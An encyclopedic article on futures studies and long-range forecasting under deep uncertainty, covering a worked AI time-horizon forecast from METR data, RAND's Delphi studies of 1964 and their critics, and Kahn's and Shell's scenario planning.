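# Long-range forecasting under deep uncertainty: the methods of futures studies and their use on advanced AI

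## What futures studies is, and when uncertainty is deep

Futures studies is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, usually over horizons of a decade or more. It took shape after 1945. Its practitioners call themselves futurists, and its applied form, done for a client or a public agency, is called foresight. *The study of the futures* (Puglisi, 2001) lists several rival names for the field, including futures research, futuristics, prospective and prognostics. Its methods include surveys of expert panels, scenarios, trend extrapolation, and workshops in which residents describe the town they would like to live in. Since about 2012, researchers have applied several of these methods to advanced artificial intelligence.

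Governments, companies and think tanks use futurists as outside consultants or permanent staff. Futurists most often work in the planning department, which the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, in *Futures Studies*, considers an awkward fit. He says planners look one to five years ahead and want to settle on one future, while futurists look five to fifty years ahead and want to keep several in view. He also complains that when planners do write scenarios, the scenarios often differ only slightly. As an advocate for futures studies, Inayatullah may overstate the contrast, but planners and futurists do work on different time horizons.

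Some futures researchers don't try to forecast. Inayatullah distinguishes predictive work from interpretive work, which compares different cultures' images of the future, and from critical work, which examines whose interests a given image of the future serves. A predictive study of population would project the number of people. An interpretive study would compare how different civilisations think about population, and a critical study would examine why people frame the problem as poor countries' birth rates and leave out rich countries' consumption. He adds participatory work, in which the people affected build the futures themselves.

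### Why "futures" is plural

Peter Bishop and Andy Hines make the usual case for the plural "futures" in *Teaching about the Future* (2012). Prediction works in a physics laboratory because the theory is good and the errors are tiny. Physicists know the mass of the electron to about a millionth of a per cent, so they can treat the figure as exact with almost no loss of accuracy. Nobody has a comparable theory of human behaviour, and the errors there are large. Nobody can know which future will occur, but people can still learn about the set of plausible futures it will come from. Bishop and Hines also assume that people have some influence over which future occurs. Most forecasters leave this assumption out and describe the world as if neither they nor their clients could change it.

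The argument works better against unqualified predictions than against probabilistic forecasts. Bishop and Hines compare knowledge of the future to knowledge of next week's weather, which comes as a set of possibilities. But meteorologists also attach a probability to each possibility. They do this every day, so anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts for 2075 this way until 2075. This is probably a better reason for leaving probabilities out of long-range work than the lack of laws of human behaviour.

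Futurists make several kinds of statement about the future. Suppose a coastal city must decide how high to build a sea wall that should last until 2075 (the figures here are invented). A prediction names one outcome, such as a sea level at the harbour 60 centimetres above today's in 2075. A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as a 50% chance that the rise will exceed 60 centimetres and a 10% chance that it will exceed a metre. A rise of 80 centimetres would refute the prediction but not the forecast, which people can judge only as one of a long run of forecasts. Both are long-range forecasts in the broad sense, because they concern what will happen, or how likely it is, ten or more years ahead.

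A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold. In one scenario for the city, polar ice melts faster from the 2040s, insurers abandon the harbour district, the port moves upriver, and the households that can afford to leave follow it. The council uses the scenario to find out whether the wall, and the tax base that pays for it, would hold up. Nobody need say how likely the scenario is, and to complain that it "did not come true" is to treat it as a prediction. A vision is a concrete image of a future that somebody wants, such as one in which the harbour district is a tidal park by 2075 and its former residents live uphill in homes they can afford. Puglisi calls work on visions normative, because it starts from a goal and looks for the steps that would lead there, while explorative work starts from the present and follows trends outward.

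### The cone of futures

Futurists classify futures as possible, plausible, probable or preferable. A possible future is any that could happen, and there is no limit to how many there are. A plausible future is one for which someone can give a credible account of how it would come about, even if it is unlikely. A probable future is one that is likely given the evidence. A preferable future is one that someone wants. This judgement is independent of the other three, so someone may prefer a future that is barely plausible.

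The boundary between possible and plausible futures matters most because it determines which futures a planner may ignore. Bishop and Hines first describe plausible futures as those with more than a negligible chance of occurring. But because they regard such probabilities as subjective, they turn to a second test, which is whether the future has a story that makes sense. A coming economic crisis passes this test, but an alien landing on the White House lawn does not. They concede that the boundary depends on what open-minded people will accept.

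These two tests can give different results. Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, because more has to happen, but detail also makes a story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion of Poland is only one of many events that could lead to a break. A convincing story is therefore weak evidence that a future belongs in the set.

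The standard picture of the future in futures studies is a cone lying on its side. Bishop and Hines credit theirs to Charles Taylor of the US Army War College. The point of the cone is the present, time runs along its length, and the outer edge marks the limit of plausibility. The cone is narrow near the point, because little can change by next month, and widens further into the future. Other versions nest probable futures inside plausible ones and plausible futures inside possible ones, with preferable futures as a separate region. Bishop and Hines also draw a version in which people's influence bends the cone towards the future they prefer. They treat influence as the product of ability and effort, so a person who makes no effort has no influence.

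The cone is a teaching aid that misleads if taken literally. Its width shows the variety of plausible futures, not their probabilities. It also widens evenly, although real uncertainty does not grow evenly with time. Demographers already know roughly how many fifty-year-olds will be alive in 2060, since all of them have been born, while the result of a close election next month may be unpredictable.

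### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, and most later writers start from his distinction. Risk covers cases where people can measure the chances, either by reasoning (as with a fair die) or by counting many similar cases. Uncertainty covers cases too unlike any others for the chances to be measured. A homeowner cannot tell whether her own house will burn, but an insurer with records of a hundred thousand houses can price the risk. The sea wall is a case of uncertainty because there is no set of similar centuries to count.

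Later theorists of subjective probability, among them Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, replied that a person who must choose between bets reveals how likely she thinks each outcome is. On this view, the council has a probability for a one-metre rise whether or not it admits to one, and Knight's distinction describes only the quality of the evidence. The reply is still persuasive, but it works best for one person deciding alone. A council's members may hold different probabilities and have no shared evidence that would bring them to agree.

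Disagreement of that kind is part of the definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes from RAND, the American policy research organisation. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities of the key quantities in it, or the value of the outcomes. For the sea wall, glaciologists may disagree about how ice sheets break up, which is a dispute about the model. They may share a model and still disagree about how likely high emissions are. Residents who accept all the numbers may still disagree about whether to save the old harbour or pay people to leave it. Uncertainty can be deep even when each expert is quite confident, if equally well-informed experts are confident of different things.

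In 2003, Warren Walker and colleagues turned the distinction into a scale running from complete determinism to total ignorance. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), Vincent Marchau, Walker and two co-editors divided the scale into four levels and called only the fourth "deep".

| Level | What the parties know | In the case of the sea wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | The height of next year's spring tides |
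| 2 | Several futures or a range, with probabilities | Storm surges in the next decade, from a century of tide records |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether the port stays, shrinks or moves by 2045 |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, and no agreed model, probabilities or values | Sea level, population and tax base together in 2075 |
| 4b | Only that they do not know | A development that nobody has thought to include |

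The level of uncertainty depends on the question rather than the subject, so questions about a single wall can provide examples of every level. Methods for planning at the fourth level, which don't rely on agreed probabilities, mostly date from after 1990.

### A worked example: when will AI complete a month of work?

A measure of AI progress shows how there can be deep uncertainty beneath ordinary uncertainty about numbers. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. It defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR wanted a scale for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, since individual benchmarks saturate too fast for that.

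Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes the calculation in *METR Time Horizons*. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model about eight times on every task. For each model it then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

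The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, so its logarithm is *a/b*. A horizon of 16 hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it reliably completes tasks of that length.

By May 2026 the best model that METR had measured, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The figure is a lower bound because METR's tasks at the time were too short to measure more. A working month is about 167 hours. The interest in that length is practical: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, propose that planners revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete software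 projects of several weeks alone. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 167 is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16}\approx 3.4$$

How long that takes depends on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gives about seven months for its original data, which cover 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts it at four months. The wait is about 14 months at four months per doubling, ending in mid-2027, or about 24 months at seven, ending in spring 2028.

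This ten-month gap reflects uncertainty about a parameter, and the starting value is uncertain too. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, one fewer doubling is needed and the waits shrink to about 10 and 17 months. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. If METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, that could bias the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. All of this is Level 2 uncertainty.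 Better data would reduce it, and in the meantime a forecaster could reasonably put a probability distribution over the possible values.

Another dispute is whether the horizon tracks general ability at all. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and AI developers train their models hardest on that kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR took up the problem in November 2026 in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found continued exponential gains on some capabilities. However, when METR asked models to design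 new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evidence from daily work points the same way. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. These rates imply a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's lower bound of 16 hours some months earlier. Growing from three hours to a working month takes 5.8 doublings, or about 23 months at the fast rate and 41 at the slow one, so the choice of measure changes the date at least as much as the choice of doubling time. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, on its own staff's tasks, and a horizon of this sort may not double every four or seven months.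 The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same company's data to argue that it grows far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Still, a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast progress, and METR's critics have a stronger case against the length of the horizon than against the claim that it is growing.

The scale is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Fithian's remedy is to fit a better curve and publish diagnostic plots with it. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General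 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that no existing measure of AI has units that stand for equal amounts of capability, so there is no scale on which claims that capability itself is growing exponentially, or has stalled, could be true.

A forecaster who gives equal odds to doubling times of four and seven months gets an average wait of about 19 months before an AI system succeeds at month-long tasks of the kind METR uses. Whether that system could also do a month of a researcher's or a manager's work depends on how the two abilities relate, and no choice of doubling time settles that. Informed people disagree about it, so in the terms of Lempert, Popper and Bankes, they have no agreed model.

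They may not agree on values either. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they give different weight to security risks and the benefits of innovation.

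## 1948 to 1975: expert panels and the first long-range forecasts of machine intelligence

RAND became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948, with the US Air Force as its main client. The Air Force bought aircraft and missiles that took years to build and stayed in service for decades, so RAND's analysts had to make assumptions about technology and politics far into the future. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, write that there were almost no tested methods for forecasting that far ahead. They argue that governments plan schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead whether or not anyone can forecast that far, so planners already rely on intuition. RAND could at least collect that intuition systematically from experts.

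Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three problems with collecting expert judgement in a face-to-face meeting. The person who talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation has nothing to do with the problem, and people bend their judgement to fit the majority's. Asking the experts separately and taking the median avoids these problems, and it guarantees that the median is no further from the truth than at least half of the individual answers. If the true answer lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those people make up at least half the group. The same reasoning works if the truth lies below. This guarantee is weak, because the median of a group whose members are all forty years out will be forty years out too.

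Delphi also takes the median of experts' estimates, but adds a controlled exchange of views. Dalkey and Helmer introduced this exchange at RAND in 1953. In their first application, experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The work stayed classified for about a decade.

In a Delphi study, the organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questionnaire, which might ask by what year an event will be as likely as not to have happened. Members answer alone and are not told who gave which answer. The organisers calculate the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and send both back. They ask anyone whose answer falls outside the range to explain it, circulate the explanations without names, and invite everyone to revise. After several rounds,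 the median is the group's answer and the range shows how far the members still disagree.

Take seven experts who say when a machine will translate a newspaper as well as a professional does (the figures are invented).

| Round | Answers in order | Median | Second to sixth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2020, never | 1990 | 1980–2020 |
| Last | 1983, 1985, 1988, 1990, 1993, 1998, 2010 | 1990 | 1985–1998 |

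A median can be calculated even when some experts answer "never", but an average cannot. The median stays at 1990 while the middle range of answers shrinks from 40 years to 13. The experts agree much more than they did, but the figures don't show that they have become more accurate. The revisions helped if the machine arrives in 1991, but if it arrives in 2030, the best answer on the panel has gone from ten years off to twenty.

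### The 1964 study

Gordon, a consultant to RAND, and Helmer, a member of its staff, tried the method on a large scale in 1963 and 1964. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those 82 worked or consulted for RAND. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned 14 or 15 replies per round on average.

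The science panel's first questionnaire asked members to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, members assigned each item probabilities over a series of periods up to and beyond 2013, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance of happening. They judged that the panel broadly agreed on ten items and sent these back with an invitation to object. They also asked again about 17 of the other 39. In the last round, they presented the majority's date for each item still in dispute alongside the minority's reasons for rejecting it.

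One of the disputed items was the popular use of drugs to control personality. The panel's median date was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, even though the minority had argued that this would take at least fifty years because research had barely begun. Gordon and Helmer had also changed the wording during the study to specify non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol. They admit they can only guess why the median changed.

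On automation, the panel worried most about jobs. Nearly everyone considered technological unemployment a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The members proposed ten remedies, from creating new kinds of work to passing laws that would protect household and service jobs from machines, and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. The three ratings were correlated. The better remedies may really have been more likely, or the panel may simply have judged the remedies it liked to be more likely.

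### How the forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check most of the dates. Gordon and Helmer show some medians only as points on a chart that lists events in date order. For these, the table below gives the range of years in which the median must fall, based on the printed dates of neighbouring events.

| Event | Panel's median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon landing and return | 1968–1970 | 1969 |
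| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Fluent from about 2016 |
| Automation of office work and services displaces a quarter of the workforce | 1974–1979 | No: US employment grew by about two fifths between 1964 and 1979 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No fusion power station yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest |
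| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | Doctors in Paris reported a lasting success in 2000 |

These few forecasts are not a fair sample of the study, but they show how much its apparent accuracy depends on the scoring method. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, Bauman (2020) finds that many of the predictions came true, including automatic translators and jobs lost to robots. Bauman mostly checks whether something happened, not when. By that standard the translation forecast succeeded, even though translation arrived about forty years after the panel's date. In 1966, when the panel expected it within roughly a decade, a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and public funding collapsed.

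Bauman does count the population forecast as a miss, and that forecast can be judged only on its timing. The panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel's median for 2000 was 5.1 billion, which was a billion too low. The panel had expected death rates to fall more slowly than they did. Its middle estimates for 2050 were ten or more deaths a year per thousand people, but the world was already below nine by 2000. Gordon and Helmer doubted this forecast at the time and suspected that another round or two of examining reasons would have made the panel less optimistic.

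The space panel correctly forecast the Moon landing, which already had a budget and a presidential deadline, but wrongly expected a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Engineers might have managed a lunar base by then, but Congress stopped funding such projects. Gordon and Helmer addressed this problem only for weapons, by asking the weapons panel for one date if present policy continued and another if the government launched a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. A single date for a technology therefore includes a forecast of how badly somebody will want it, and experts on the technology have no special knowledge of that.

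On some questions the panels never agreed. The automation panel's median date for a direct brain-computer link that would extend human intelligence was 2010, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, with a range of 1990 to never. Ranges this wide are probably the most useful result a Delphi study can produce on such a question, because readers can see from them that they shouldn't plan around the median.

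### The machine that passes an IQ test

The question behind the forecast of machine intelligence changed between rounds, so the forecast is less firm than it looks. In the second questionnaire, the automation panel estimated when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the members answered "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced the question with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

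Gordon and Helmer offer this as an example of how clearer wording brings experts together, but the experts converged mostly because the new question was easier. A machine could pass an IQ test and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel's membership also changed, with 10 replies in the second round, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation figures imply that 26 people replied on automation at some stage and that only four of them answered all four questionnaires, so nobody can tell how much of the shift from 1995 to 1990 came from people changing their minds.

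The panel was also unusually sure of itself. Across all the forecasts with median dates up to 2020, Gordon and Helmer found that the experts' disagreement grew with distance. If the median date lay *x* years ahead, the interquartile range ran on average from

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{5}{3}x$$

years ahead. For a machine expected in 1990, 26 years after the study, this gives a range of about 1981 to 2007. The panel's range was ten years narrower than that. They found another regularity among events with median dates up to 2000, which was that the experts' 90% date lay about 1.8 times as far off as their 50% date. On that ratio, the panel would have been 90% confident of a high-IQ machine by about 2011.

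The panel had some reason for optimism. At MIT, Thomas Evans had just written a program that solved geometric analogy puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but people had to describe the figures for it first. The first machines that could take in a printed question and its diagram, on any subject, were the language models of 2023, about 33 years after the date the panel had forecast. It is debatable exactly when one of them passed an IQ of 150, because only about one person in 2,300 scores that high and tests are imprecise at that level.

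Gordon and Helmer were candid about most of these weaknesses. They thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that too many people had dropped in and out, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views. They were less willing to accept the objection that a published forecast can change the thing it describes, so that no forecaster could ever state a correct probability. Let *f(x)* be the chance of an event once the panel has announced that its chance is *x*. A correct announcement needs a value at which

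$$f(x)=x$$

If *f* is continuous, such a value always exists. *f(x)* is at least *x* when *x* = 0 and at most *x* when *x* = 1, so the two must be equal for some *x* from 0 to 1. Suppose that announcing a war as impossible would make governments careless and leave its chance at 30%, while announcing it as certain would frighten them into cutting the chance to 10%. If the chance falls linearly between these points, *f(x)* = 0.3 − 0.2*x*, and the panel can truthfully announce 25%. So forecasting such events involves no contradiction, but this gives a panel little practical help, because *f* is harder to estimate than the probability the panel started with.

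### Dalkey's experiments

Delphi spread quickly after 1964, mainly among companies that wanted forecasts of technology. Dalkey estimated that by 1969 well over a hundred studies had recently been completed, were under way or were planned. In 1968, he and his colleagues at RAND ran about ten experiments to test whether the feedback between rounds helped, which nobody had established. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to take part in 14 groups of 11 to 30. The students answered some 350 factual questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, chosen so that they could make an informed guess and the experimenters could look up the answer.

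First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students saw the median and quartiles, their answers moved towards the median, and more often than not the median itself moved closer to the truth. The median improved only a little, though, and the large gains in accuracy came from students whose first answers were far from it and who then moved closer.

It was less clear whether Delphi produced more accurate answers than discussion. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten by discussion. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussions on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that favourable to questionnaires would occur about one time in eight, and Dalkey accepts that the result is not significant by itself. In a second experiment,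 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the feedback and answered again. Their median improved on 8 questions and worsened on 4. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, after which the median improved on 9 and worsened on 8.

Dalkey found stronger support in a study by Campbell, whose graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and the groups that worked however they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had all the groups discuss a few of the indices face to face. The Delphi groups' answers mostly got worse, while the other groups' answers mostly got better. This evidence fits well with Dalkey's narrower conclusion that discussion has no demonstrated advantage over taking a median. In his summary, he also claims that discussion tends to make group estimates less accurate, but his only evidence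 for this was a few small experiments that partly disagree.

He also tested the common belief that a group which agrees is more likely to be right. For each question, he compared the spread of the answers with the error of the group's median,

$$E=\left|\ln\frac{\text{median}}{\text{true answer}}\right|$$

so that a median of twice the truth, or half of it, has an error of 0.69. The correlation between spread and error was only 0.26. When Dalkey averaged the errors of questions with a similar spread, though, the average rose in proportion to the spread. Agreement is therefore a sign of accuracy over many questions and a poor guide to any one of them.

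This relation holds for the first round, when the students had not yet seen each other's answers. Agreement in later rounds is weaker evidence, because the organisers have shown everyone the middle of the group's answers. In the worked example above, the first-round range of 40 years is the better guide to how much the seven experts know.

Dalkey thought that short-range predictions behaved much like almanac questions, and Campbell's results suggest the same. Neither tested forecasts thirty years ahead. A student estimating the number of telephones in Africa can reason from the number at home and the size of Africa, but an expert guessing the date of an invention that first requires a discovery may have nothing comparable to use. Averaging a panel's forecasts doesn't remove an error that all its members share.

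### Sackman's critique and the replies

By the early 1970s, researchers had applied the method's general approach to artificial intelligence. In *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler and colleagues asked AI specialists when particular products of AI might arrive and how they might affect society. Asking about products was better than asking about the most significant intelligence on earth, because people can usually tell whether a product is on sale. But the specialists still had to judge demand, cost and public acceptance, in which they had little expertise. Delphi studies of AI became common only much later.

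RAND itself then published the harshest attack on Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and judged the method by the standards psychologists set for questionnaires and experiments. He found that organisers chose "experts" in ways nobody could replicate, and that the experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He also found that organisers asked vague questions and panels answered them hastily. He attributed the reported consensus to group suggestion, since each round shows dissenters how far their answers are from everyone else's. Above all, almost nobody had checked the forecasts against anything outside the panel. He wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it by experiment.

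Several of these charges apply to the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that many of its questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. RAND supplied about half of the experts, and changes of mind could not be separated from changes in the panel's membership. Sackman also concluded that the results of most Delphi studies are probably unreliable and invalid, though he described this as suggested, not proven. He declined to compare Delphi with rival methods, which leaves Gordon and Helmer's main defence unanswered. They never claimed that a Delphi panel was reliable, only that it was better than the casual guess or committee that a planner would otherwise use, and that most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to those alternatives.

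Delphi's defenders answered Sackman in 1975 in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the method's purpose, which was to draw out considered judgement on matters where nobody has knowledge to report. Peter Goldschmidt accused Sackman of blaming the technique for the mistakes of people who had used it badly.

Goldschmidt's reply is fair about the wording of questions and the choice of panels, since an organiser can improve both, but it doesn't answer the criticism about validation. Even with the most careful study in 1964, researchers would have had to wait until 1990 to learn whether its IQ-test machine had arrived. Experiments on questions with known answers continued for decades, but they can only partly substitute for that check. Coates's reply concedes more than he seems to have intended. If a Delphi study is a way of getting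 experts to think and exchange reasons, then the reasons are its main product, and planners should not take its median dates as forecasts, even though most readers of Delphi studies want the dates.

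## 1960 to 1985: scenarios, cross-impact analysis and world models

A Delphi study produces a list of events with dates. The 1964 panels forecast automation, population and war separately, so planners could not tell from the results how mass unemployment might affect the chance of a war, or which later dates would change if an early forecast proved wrong. Between about 1960 and 1985, researchers developed several ways of studying events together, including written scenarios, tables of which events were compatible, and computer models of the whole world.

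### Kahn's scenarios and the surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn, a physicist who studied nuclear war at RAND, left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold similar analysis to companies. The institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a series of events leading up to a given situation, such as a war. To write one, an analyst starts from a crisis that resembles the present, works out what each government would do next, and notes where a different decision would change what happens. Each of these branches can become its own scenario.

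Kahn's Hudson Institute argued that writing scenarios in detail made analysts face problems they could skip when they wrote in general terms. Scenarios could also serve as artificial case histories, which was useful because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Critics complained that some scenarios were paranoid and that others were so unrealistic that they misled people. The institute replied that nobody can be sure a scenario is unrealistic when the future is unknown, and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion. This reply makes it hard to say what would count as a failed scenario. An invented case history can expose a gap in a plan, but it is not evidence of how a government would behave, because it contains only what its author put into it.

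In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener extended the approach from single crises to the whole world over 33 years. They had outlined their framework that summer in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They started with a "multifold trend" of 13 tendencies that they expected to continue together, including population growth, urbanisation, rising literacy and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They extended these tendencies into a "surprise-free" projection, an early form of what futurists now call the baseline future. They then changed some assumptions to produce "canonical variations" in three families: a more integrated world, a more inward-looking world, and a world in greater disarray.

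A surprise-free projection need not be likely. If a major surprise has a 5% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years, the chance of 33 years without one is

$$0.95^{33}\approx 0.18$$

The projection is a useful point of comparison because each variation shows what would follow if a particular assumption failed. But this helps only if the variations include the surprise that happens. Kahn and Wiener also listed technical innovations they thought likely by 2000, and Muehlhauser (2016) later scored some of them in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

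### Pierre Wack and the oil scenarios

Shell was an early client of Kahn's. Since 1965 it had planned six years ahead with a computerised system built on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing as before. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, began experimenting with scenarios as an alternative. In 1971 he moved to the London planning group, where he worked with Ted Newland.

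Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early French attempt at scenario planning. The planners were unsure whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, so they combined the two answers to each question into four scenarios. Wack found these nearly useless because managers already knew that both matters were uncertain, and the scenarios did not help them choose what to do.

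Wack's solution was to look first for what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can expect a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad a few days later. Planners would then turn to the critical uncertainties, which are important developments whose outcome is still open.

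Wack's team expected oil imports to rise much faster than before, because American oil production had peaked, American gas production was levelling off, and Japan's oil demand was growing by about 20% a year. Only the Middle East could supply the extra imports. Most companies assumed that it would, but Wack's team asked whether the producing countries would want to. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and during inflation oil left in the ground would keep its value better than money in a bank. Iran could use the money, but its reserves would start to shrink, so it would gain by charging more for each barrel. Countries such as Indonesia needed all the revenue they could get but lacked the reserves. Wack concluded that the producers would limit output and prices would rise sharply. The timing, the size of the increase and the response of governments remained uncertain.

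In September 1972, the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top management. Three of them assumed a disruption of supply in about 1975, when an agreement between the oil companies and producers was due for renegotiation. They differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the resulting problem. The other three assumed there would be enough oil. Wack included these mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual.

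One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required oil companies to find vast new reserves in every major oil region, producers to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply when there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. If there had been three regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all three would have been

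$$0.3^3=0.027$$

before allowing for the other two miracles. This was a good use of a scenario. People tend to find detailed stories too believable, as Tversky and Kahneman showed, and "business as usual" escapes scrutiny because nobody writes out its details. Wack wrote them out, and managers could see how many things had to go right.

By 1973 the team regarded the disruption as certain and dropped the scenarios without it. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late, and used them to estimate Shell's regret if it prepared too early. Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done.

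### Did the scenarios help Shell?

In October 1973, war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut output and embargoed some customers, and oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. Management writers have often said that Shell foresaw the crisis and was ready for it. The company's internal documents can be used to check whether Shell foresaw it. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviews many of them in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022).

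| Date of Shell's work | What the planners expected |
|---|---|
| January 1971 | Oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985 |
| September 1972 | In half of the scenarios, a disruption of supply around 1975 |
| January 1973 | $6.15 a barrel in the most expensive scenario, "Energy Crisis" |
| May 1973 | A serious threat to industrial economies, needing urgent attention from governments |

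The official price of the main Saudi crude reached $11.65 in January 1974. Shell's planners had foreseen this kind of event, but they expected it about two years later than it came, and their highest price was little more than half the actual one. They still did better than most. Nuno Luis Madureira, writing in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (edited by Bösch and Graf, 2014), found that Western officials and companies generally expected a price of $3 to $4.50 in 1985, in 1971 dollars. The average price after the two oil shocks of the 1970s was about $10 in the same dollars. But Madureira also credits James Akins, an American diplomat, with anticipating the crisis, so careful study of the producers' interests may have mattered more than the scenario format.

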